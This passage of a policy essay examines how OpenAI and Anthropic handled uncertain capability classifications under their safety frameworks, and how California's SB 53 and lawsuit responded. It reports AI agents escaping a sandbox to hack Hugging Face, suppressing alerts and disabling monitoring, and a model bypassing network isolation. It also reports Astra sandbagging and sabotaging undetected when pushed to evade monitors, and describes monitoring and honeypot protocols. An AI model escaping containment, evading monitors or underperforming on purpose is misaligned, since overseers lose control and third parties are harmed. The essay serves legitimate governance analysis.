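The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the column of OpenAI's framework that describes the risk. OpenAI warned there that a model with long-range autonomy that could also bypass sandboxes and monitoring might compromise the company's ability to manage all other risks. The requirement is in the next column and contains no such condition, but OpenAI reads the condition into it. This makes some sense, because if the danger arises only when a model has both abilities, a model with just one may not need the safeguard.

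An appendix to the framework makes that reading harder to accept. It lists several claims a developer can establish to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. The first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which the developer would support with tests of long-range autonomy. Cybersecurity is the only category whose High threshold calls for this appendix. If the requirement applied only to models that already had long-range autonomy, it would be odd to let a developer meet it by showing that a model lacks that autonomy.

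Another table in the framework is less clear about when a misalignment safeguards report is due. Its entry on long-range autonomy calls for one if a model has "High or Critical capabilities in any of the Tracked Categories". Read literally, this covers every model that reaches High, including in biology. But the table lists "potential" responses to abilities that OpenAI is still studying, and a neighbouring entry refers to a "discovered" capability, so the report may be due only after OpenAI has found that a model is autonomous.

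On balance, the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The choice of reading matters less in practice than it might seem, because either one allowed OpenAI to go ahead with a model that lacked long-range autonomy. But the Midas Project's reading required OpenAI to establish that lack of autonomy as part of its case for the safeguards, while OpenAI's own reading required such a case only if OpenAI found that the model was autonomous.

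### A second ability that OpenAI could not measure well

The burden of proof mattered because the model's autonomy was uncertain too. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate" the ability on these tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, even though it had handled its doubt about hacking by assuming that the model might have reached the threshold.

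The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3-Codex's performance on simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's CAISI observed the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. But the framework's definition is demanding. It requires a model to be able to carry out a severe attack by itself and deceive people when the attack requires it. GPT-5.3-Codex had failed every multistage challenge in CyScenarioBench. OpenAI could have built a reasonable argument from this evidence, but it published only its conclusion.

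The framework also lets a developer rely on evidence that a model is well aligned, or on oversight that prevents harmful actions. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal models for five months and saw signs that GPT-5.3-Codex had little tendency to misbehave. But it reviewed the activity afterwards, and it conceded that this would not prevent harm well enough for a safeguards report on internal deployment.

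Apollo Research found that the model rarely concealed its actions. When instructed to sabotage AI research tasks, however, it scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. This is a further reason for caution, because a model that seldom misbehaves but is good at sabotage needs better oversight than one that would fail if it tried.

### The dispute over Critical in July 2026

Five months later, OpenAI's agents did break out of a test environment during internal hacking tests. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that was used only inside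 the company and ran with reduced safeguards.

Some critics thought this model had already crossed the higher threshold. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes Calvin as saying it "looks awfully like" the model met the Critical definition. Johnston agreed, based on a plain reading of the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

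Under the framework, a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. One is to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A single incident can't establish that a model can do this. Johnston acknowledged that the attack might not have involved the most severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system.

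The other is to devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal. The incident fits this description much better. OpenAI says no human directed the agents to do what they did, and the framework gives attacks that use previously unknown flaws as an example of novel operations. But Hugging Face may not count as a hardened target, and an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents may not show what a single model can do.

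If the model had reached Critical, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether it had done so. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), OpenAI halted some "internal activities" involving a new model in August, which is less than halting development. But the framework has no rule for a model that might be Critical, so the critics could demand an explanation but could not prove a breach.

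The attack also revived the February complaint. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity, and the agents had reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. If he was right about their autonomy, OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment even under its own narrower reading.

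OpenAI could reply that a test is not a deployment, but that would expose a gap in the framework, because a model has the fewest protections during testing. The framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses, in order to measure the model's full ability, so safety depends heavily on the isolation of the test environment. Several states' attorneys general complained in a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that OpenAI had failed to confirm that its environment was isolated.

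### Anthropic's change to ASL-3 security

A developer can also reduce what a level requires and then meet every requirement. Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The previous version had counted employees among the attackers that ASL-3 security must resist. According to the policy's change log, the new version excludes "sophisticated insiders", the employees who can get access to the weights.

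Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised the change. Outsiders don't know how many employees have this kind of access, but if many do, the amendment removed much of the protection against theft by insiders. He also objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it.

The amendment complied with Anthropic's policy, which allowed changes, and Anthropic disclosed it. Concentrating on outside thieves first is also defensible, since a determined employee whose job involves handling the weights is hard to stop. But the amendment weakens the claim that Anthropic applied a standard fixed in advance. A company that can't rule out a dangerous capability has a strong incentive to revise the requirements as the launch approaches, and the public can't tell whether it would have met the old ones.

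SB 53 might not prevent a similar change today. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company publishes any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days of making it. A developer following that rule could relax a requirement, release the model the next week and explain the change afterwards.

### What California has done

In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation into GPT-5.3-Codex, and he has announced no finding on the Midas Project's complaint. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), his office opened a formal investigation into the later attack on Hugging Face and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The subpoena also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models.

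California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and that it missed signs that agents were escaping in the weeks before the attack. The title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* had reported that the July incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

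Part of the lawsuit concerns the same danger as the disputed clause. According to the Associated Press, Attorney General Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's report that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also called OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that he wants the court to order secure test environments and monitoring, with penalties of $2,500 per violation.

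OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and published reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and a ruling might not settle what OpenAI's framework required when the company released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Who checked before release

Outside organisations tested Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex before release, but the companies classified the models themselves. CAISI tried GPT-5.3-Codex on real software, in addition to the tests by Irregular, Apollo and AISI.

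None of GPT-5.3-Codex's outside testers reported checking whether OpenAI had applied every measure the High level required. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group was responsible for that check and used an internal safeguards report containing details that OpenAI does not publish. The Midas Project had to rely on published documents for its own check, which it made after the model was on sale.

OpenAI's framework makes outside review largely optional. The company seeks independent tests of a model's capabilities or safeguards if it decides that a release warrants them, and the Safety Advisory Group "may opt" for outside opinions. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so they could notice a missing safeguard before outsiders do. They can also report suspected violations.

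### What the law requires when a model's status is undetermined

SB 53 makes companies follow their published frameworks but leaves them to decide how to handle a model they can't classify. A company with a rule like the one in Anthropic's 2025 policy would have to apply the stricter safeguards, while a company with OpenAI's text could choose whether to apply them. Enforcing these promises therefore gives the public some protection, but it also gives companies a reason to make them vaguer.

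Since May 2026, OpenAI has used its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53. This framework does not contain the disputed misalignment clause. It includes loss of control among its risk categories, but calls most of the relevant risk tiers exploratory and commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safety measures. According to OpenAI, practices that go beyond legal requirements remain in the older *Preparedness Framework*. A repeat of the February complaint could therefore fail under SB 53 even if the Midas Project's reading of the older framework is correct.

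The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals with uncertainty more directly, by requiring developers who sign it to set criteria for accepting a risk and apply them with a safety margin. The margin must cover weaknesses in the tests, such as a failure to bring out a model's full ability, and the chance that attackers will get around the safeguards. If the risk is still unacceptable, the developer can't simply proceed. An inconclusive test should therefore count against release under weak safeguards, although the developer judges how large the margin should be.

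OpenAI counts its precautionary classifications as such a margin. It also promises to document why it considers a risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions could undermine that judgement. If it finds that it has not followed the Code, it promises to draw up a plan to correct the problem. The Code generally calls for independent outside evaluation, except for models similar to ones already judged safe or when no qualified evaluator is available. In its public summary, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input.

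New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Illinois will also require audits from 2028. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal safeguards report could have checked whether the company met the misalignment requirement, but would still have had to choose between the two readings of the clause.

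Fortune reported in August that, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by adding tougher cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Such a rule would cover the testing stage, where OpenAI's framework relied heavily on a sandbox that failed.

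## Does the provisional status ever end?

A developer can end a provisional classification by clearing the model or by finding that it has crossed the threshold. It can also leave the question open until a newer model replaces the old one. Since May 2025, five prominent models have received extra safeguards while their status was uncertain. Google cleared one, and OpenAI found that another had crossed the threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI do not appear to have published an answer for the other three.

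| Model | Threshold in doubt | When the doubt arose | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | May 2025, at release | No published finding apparent |
| ChatGPT agent | High in biology and chemistry | July 2025, at release | No published finding apparent |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google's critical level for weapons of mass destruction | August 2025, at release | Google cleared it by November 2025, under a revised definition |
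| GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cybersecurity | February 2026, at release | OpenAI still wrote "treated as High" in September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | August 2026, during development | OpenAI found that it had crossed the threshold, 25 days later and before release |

### The classifications that stayed open

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it was still evaluating whether the model needed ASL-3, and it left open a return to ASL-2. It appears to have neither reached a final finding nor moved the model back to ASL-2.

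Anthropic became more definite about later models. By June 2026, it said that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift. But that doesn't establish whether Opus 4, released 13 months earlier, could do the same. The laboratory trial with 153 novices doesn't establish this either, because participants could use several companies' models and the results don't isolate the effect of Opus 4.

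Leaving the question open does the public little harm as long as adequate safeguards stay on, but the developer never learns how good its tests were. If Anthropic had found that Opus 4 was well below CBRN-3, it would have known that the model's result in the bioweapons-acquisition trial was a false alarm, and it could have adjusted the cut-off for the next model. If it had found the opposite, it would have had reason to recheck Claude Sonnet 4, which it had cleared on the same set of tests. A company that classifies ten models as a precaution and resolves none of the cases can't tell whether "cannot rule out" usually means a one in twenty or a nineteen in twenty chance that a model has reached the threshold.

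OpenAI does not seem to have replaced its precautionary classification in biology with a finding. Looking back in August 2026, it wrote that its models had "approached" the High threshold in June 2025, and described the safeguards it had prepared at the time. It mentioned no later finding that a model had crossed the threshold.

Two months before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI was already planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025), a short Bloomberg item. This assumption gives the company time to build safeguards and lets it apply them without waiting for proof of danger. But it also gives the company little reason to find out whether the current model poses that risk, since the next one will be treated the same way regardless of the answer.

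OpenAI's wording has since varied. In August 2026, it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest public model at the time, "at the High (rather than Critical) threshold", which sounds like a finding. Less than a month later, *Path to Astra* (2026) still described OpenAI's February model as the first the company had "treated as High". By then the difference in wording mattered less, because the same post announced that a newer model had crossed the next threshold up.

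### How doubt slowed the development of Astra

OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August 2026, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests, that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra. It announced this the next day. Unlike the models in the earlier cases, Astra was still under development.

That difference matters because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". A company can wait until launch to settle whether a model is High, but if the model might be Critical, it has to decide during development whether its own staff should be running it, and under what protections.

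Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework has no rule for a model that only might be Critical, so OpenAI appears to have gone further than it had to.

OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and stronger protection and encryption of the weights. If Astra was already above the threshold, OpenAI could argue that it met the framework's requirement to halt because it specified safeguards on the day it announced its doubt and stopped any work that did not comply.

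Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra met the new requirements, but a significant number of tasks were still on hold until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Before the Hugging Face attack, it had mainly monitored the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all evaluations that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. From 7 August, the requirement covered every use of Astra with tools.

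The monitoring begins with classifiers that read the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, on-call staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

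This procedure handles doubt more strictly than the framework does. If the staff reach no conclusion within a time limit, the work should stop. The classification of a model has no comparable time limit.

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, mainly because of the Hugging Face attack. Its August post gave both the attack and the doubt about Astra as reasons for slowing down, but in September the company explained that it had paused the training after the attack to harden its systems. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* also attributes the pause to the attack, in which Astra played no part.

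Doubt about whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold limited how OpenAI could develop the model. A larger training run, for future versions of Astra, stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it once the new security requirements were in place. The company did not announce whether Astra had crossed the threshold until four days later.

### The tests that settled the question

One of OpenAI's tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but the result was hard to interpret because the vulnerabilities were already public and Astra might have seen solutions during training.

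OpenAI therefore built its own version from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. These flaws had become public more recently, and OpenAI labelled the set June–August 2026. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers.

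Experts then led tests against a browser and an operating system that had been hardened against attack. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws into a complete attack. When the browser opened a web page Astra had prepared, the attack broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, Astra combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control of the machine. OpenAI concluded from all this evidence that the model met the Critical threshold.

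These tests could confirm the danger because they closely resembled the dangerous act. A tester can safely let a model attack a private copy of a real browser and then report the flaws. Biology has no equivalent test, so the quick answer on Astra is weak evidence that Anthropic could have resolved its doubt about Opus 4 as quickly.

The speed also depended on the result. One working attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence that a model can carry out such attacks. If Astra had failed, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the model lacked the ability, the testers had failed to elicit it, or the model had deliberately underperformed. A model just below the threshold might therefore have stayed in doubt for much longer.

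Even so, the published evidence does not quite match OpenAI's definition. The condition about unknown flaws requires attacks on "many" critical systems, but OpenAI described complete attacks on only one browser and one operating system, and did not say how much the experts guided the model. When it announced the result, OpenAI also paraphrased its own standard, saying Astra could work "without a person guiding each step", which is a lower bar than working without any human intervention.

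The browser attack may better fit the definition's other condition, a novel attack on a hardened target, but OpenAI did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met. The finding was a judgement on the evidence as a whole, and any error was probably on the side of caution. It would still be difficult to say how much evidence is enough when applying the same standard to the next model.

### What OpenAI did with the answer

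OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and stated in the same post that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to satisfy the framework. It still released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, two days later.

No Critical safeguards had been specified in advance, so OpenAI worked out the requirements while testing the first model that had to meet them. It decided that the requirements had to cover both people misusing the model and the model acting without authorisation, and that the risk of unauthorised action existed during development as well as after release.

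OpenAI trained Astra to refuse misuse more reliably. On a set of jailbreak tests for cybersecurity, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also trained it to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts the company considers higher-risk, and uses classifiers and account monitoring as additional safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Other defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

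OpenAI relied first on better training and then on monitoring to guard against unauthorised actions. It used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack to build "honeypot" tests, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI does not state in its post how many tests it ran. If Astra made no attempts in 100 tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

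At launch, OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes committed sabotage undetected too. OpenAI thought this risk might be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor when not told to evade anything. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour.

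The order of events was much better with Astra than in the earlier cases. Customers used Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex while their developers were unsure what the models could do. Only OpenAI's staff and testers used Astra before the company knew what it could do, and the public got the model afterward. OpenAI also used what it had learned to decide who could use the most dangerous abilities.

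That answer was also easier for OpenAI to give before the launch. A company that finds its released model dangerous has to explain why it is on sale. Before the launch, OpenAI could present the finding alongside the safeguards it had just built. In August the company had planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test Astra's capabilities, but it decided for itself that the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders had two days between that announcement and the release, and OpenAI withheld the detailed system card until launch.

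### Whether doubt counts at the higher thresholds

If Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed any capability threshold, its 2025 policy required the company to assume that it had. However, admitting doubt was much less burdensome at some thresholds than at others.

Anthropic launched Opus 4 despite doubt about CBRN-3, but doubt about CBRN-4 would probably have blocked the launch because the company had no published ASL-4 standard to apply. In its announcement, quoted in Obsolete, Anthropic said it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard". The test results placed the model much further from CBRN-4 than from CBRN-3, so the prospect of a blocked launch need not have influenced the finding. Still, outsiders had most reason to check a finding of this kind, where doubt would probably have stopped the developer from releasing its model.

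OpenAI's handling of Astra is evidence that a company will sometimes admit doubt even when doing so sets back its own work. OpenAI had no finished safeguards for Critical, so its announcement led it to pause work on its most important unreleased model. But the company was under unusual scrutiny in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and it is hard to know whether it would have done the same under less.

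OpenAI also did not extend this treatment to every model in question. It described Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so the research model mainly responsible for the July attack had not received that designation, although critics thought it fitted the definition. In its posts about Astra, OpenAI did not explain whether it had tried to rule out Critical for the research model, or how it had done so.

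Sandbagging could make thresholds even harder to rule out. Astra showed skill at sandbagging only when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, which does not prove that it deceived its testers in ordinary evaluations. But if low scores stop being good evidence, a company that strictly followed Anthropic's 2025 rule might eventually have to treat every strong model as above any threshold that only low scores could rule out. At the highest threshold, where it had no safeguards to activate, the company would have to stop unless it developed them in time or changed the rule.

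In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), suggests a broader, industry-wide approach in which American law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace of development. A risk assessment can describe how uncertain a developer is, which a label such as ASL-3 or High can't. But the developer still needs a rule for how much uncertainty it will accept before it holds a model back.

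Amodei's proposal does not clearly provide an end to the provisional status. As quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he would block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security improve to match. Read literally, this covers a model that has reached a threshold, as OpenAI's framework does. A law with that wording would leave a developer with inconclusive results to decide for itself whether the restriction applied.

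The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independently audited risk assessments and has found the companies' existing reports informative, often because they contain embarrassing admissions. But thezvi asks who would audit the reports and who would decide whether they are good enough, and warns that any developer could game the requirement. As an example, thezvi cites the compliance framework that Anthropic wrote for SB 53, separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and describes this arrangement as one submission for the law and another "for real".

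According to Business Standard, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in November 2026 that developers should have safeguards in place before their systems cross each of a series of thresholds. A developer that did this would have less need to know exactly when a model had crossed one. But the thresholds would be based on how far a system's intelligence exceeds that of humans, and there is no agreed way to measure that. Business Standard also notes that neither company has clearly defined when a model becomes too capable to deploy.

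### Models held back for other reasons

In autumn 2026, both companies delayed models or training runs. Most of these delays had little to do with unresolved questions about what a model could do, so they are weak evidence that developers now wait in cases where they had previously released models with precautionary safeguards.

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training exploited a configuration error to get around the company's network isolation and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company knew what the model had done, but it needed to fix the systems that were supposed to contain the model.

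A week later, OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had released at the start of the month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the new version "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, 2026). It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. This was a finding about how the model tends to behave, not doubt about whether it had crossed a capability threshold.

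OpenAI had justified the release of GPT-6 Astra partly by the model's respect for restrictions, and had called it the company's most aligned model to date. Less than four weeks later, it judged that the model's successor fell short on much the same quality. A favourable finding about one model's behaviour therefore gives only limited assurance about the next, and OpenAI has to repeat the tests for each version.

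OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for three stages. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain models. When its staff begin to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. At public release, it adds protection against large-scale misuse. IT之家 reports that OpenAI also asks for safety cases, with stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and accepts that this will slow its releases. Training environments for its most advanced models no longer connect to the live internet, and a central control can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds.

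Tying protections to each stage gives OpenAI more chances to slow a model down when it has doubts, and it can discover a problem before its staff start using the model widely. But the measures IT之家 describes mostly concern alignment and containment, and OpenAI could not use them to determine whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Anthropic announced several delays on 30 November. It postponed its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the company had also pushed back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay.

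Amodei's reasons concerned the pace of AI development. He had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. METR then reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic used the extra time to move technical staff to safety and security work, and reported that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

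| Decision | Main reason | Did it respond to an open capability evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause on Astra work that missed the new controls (August) | It could not rule out Critical capability | Yes |
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning (summer) | The Hugging Face attack | Only in part |
| OpenAI's 11-day stop to training and evaluation (September) | A model got around network isolation | No |
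| OpenAI's delay of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Unauthorised behaviour | No |
| Anthropic's delay of pre-training (November to January) | More time for safety and security work | No |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (announced in November) | To slow AI's contribution to building its successors | No |

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and said that Anthropic may lengthen the period. The wait could give evaluators time to work, but as Anthropic has described it, it ends after a fixed number of days whether or not they have reached a conclusion. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the training delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

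These delays weaken the argument that competition makes waiting impractical. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes him on "costly delays". OpenAI also said that its September pause hurt it competitively. Both companies delayed anyway. OpenAI settled the question about Astra in 25 days, which was shorter than Anthropic's training delay, so at least in cybersecurity, finishing an evaluation before release can take less time than delays the companies have accepted for other reasons.

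Anthropic's pause on releases may be narrower than it sounds. Scripps News reports that the company had continued to release new models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might get ahead, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. On thezvi's reading, Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would know it had reached that point.
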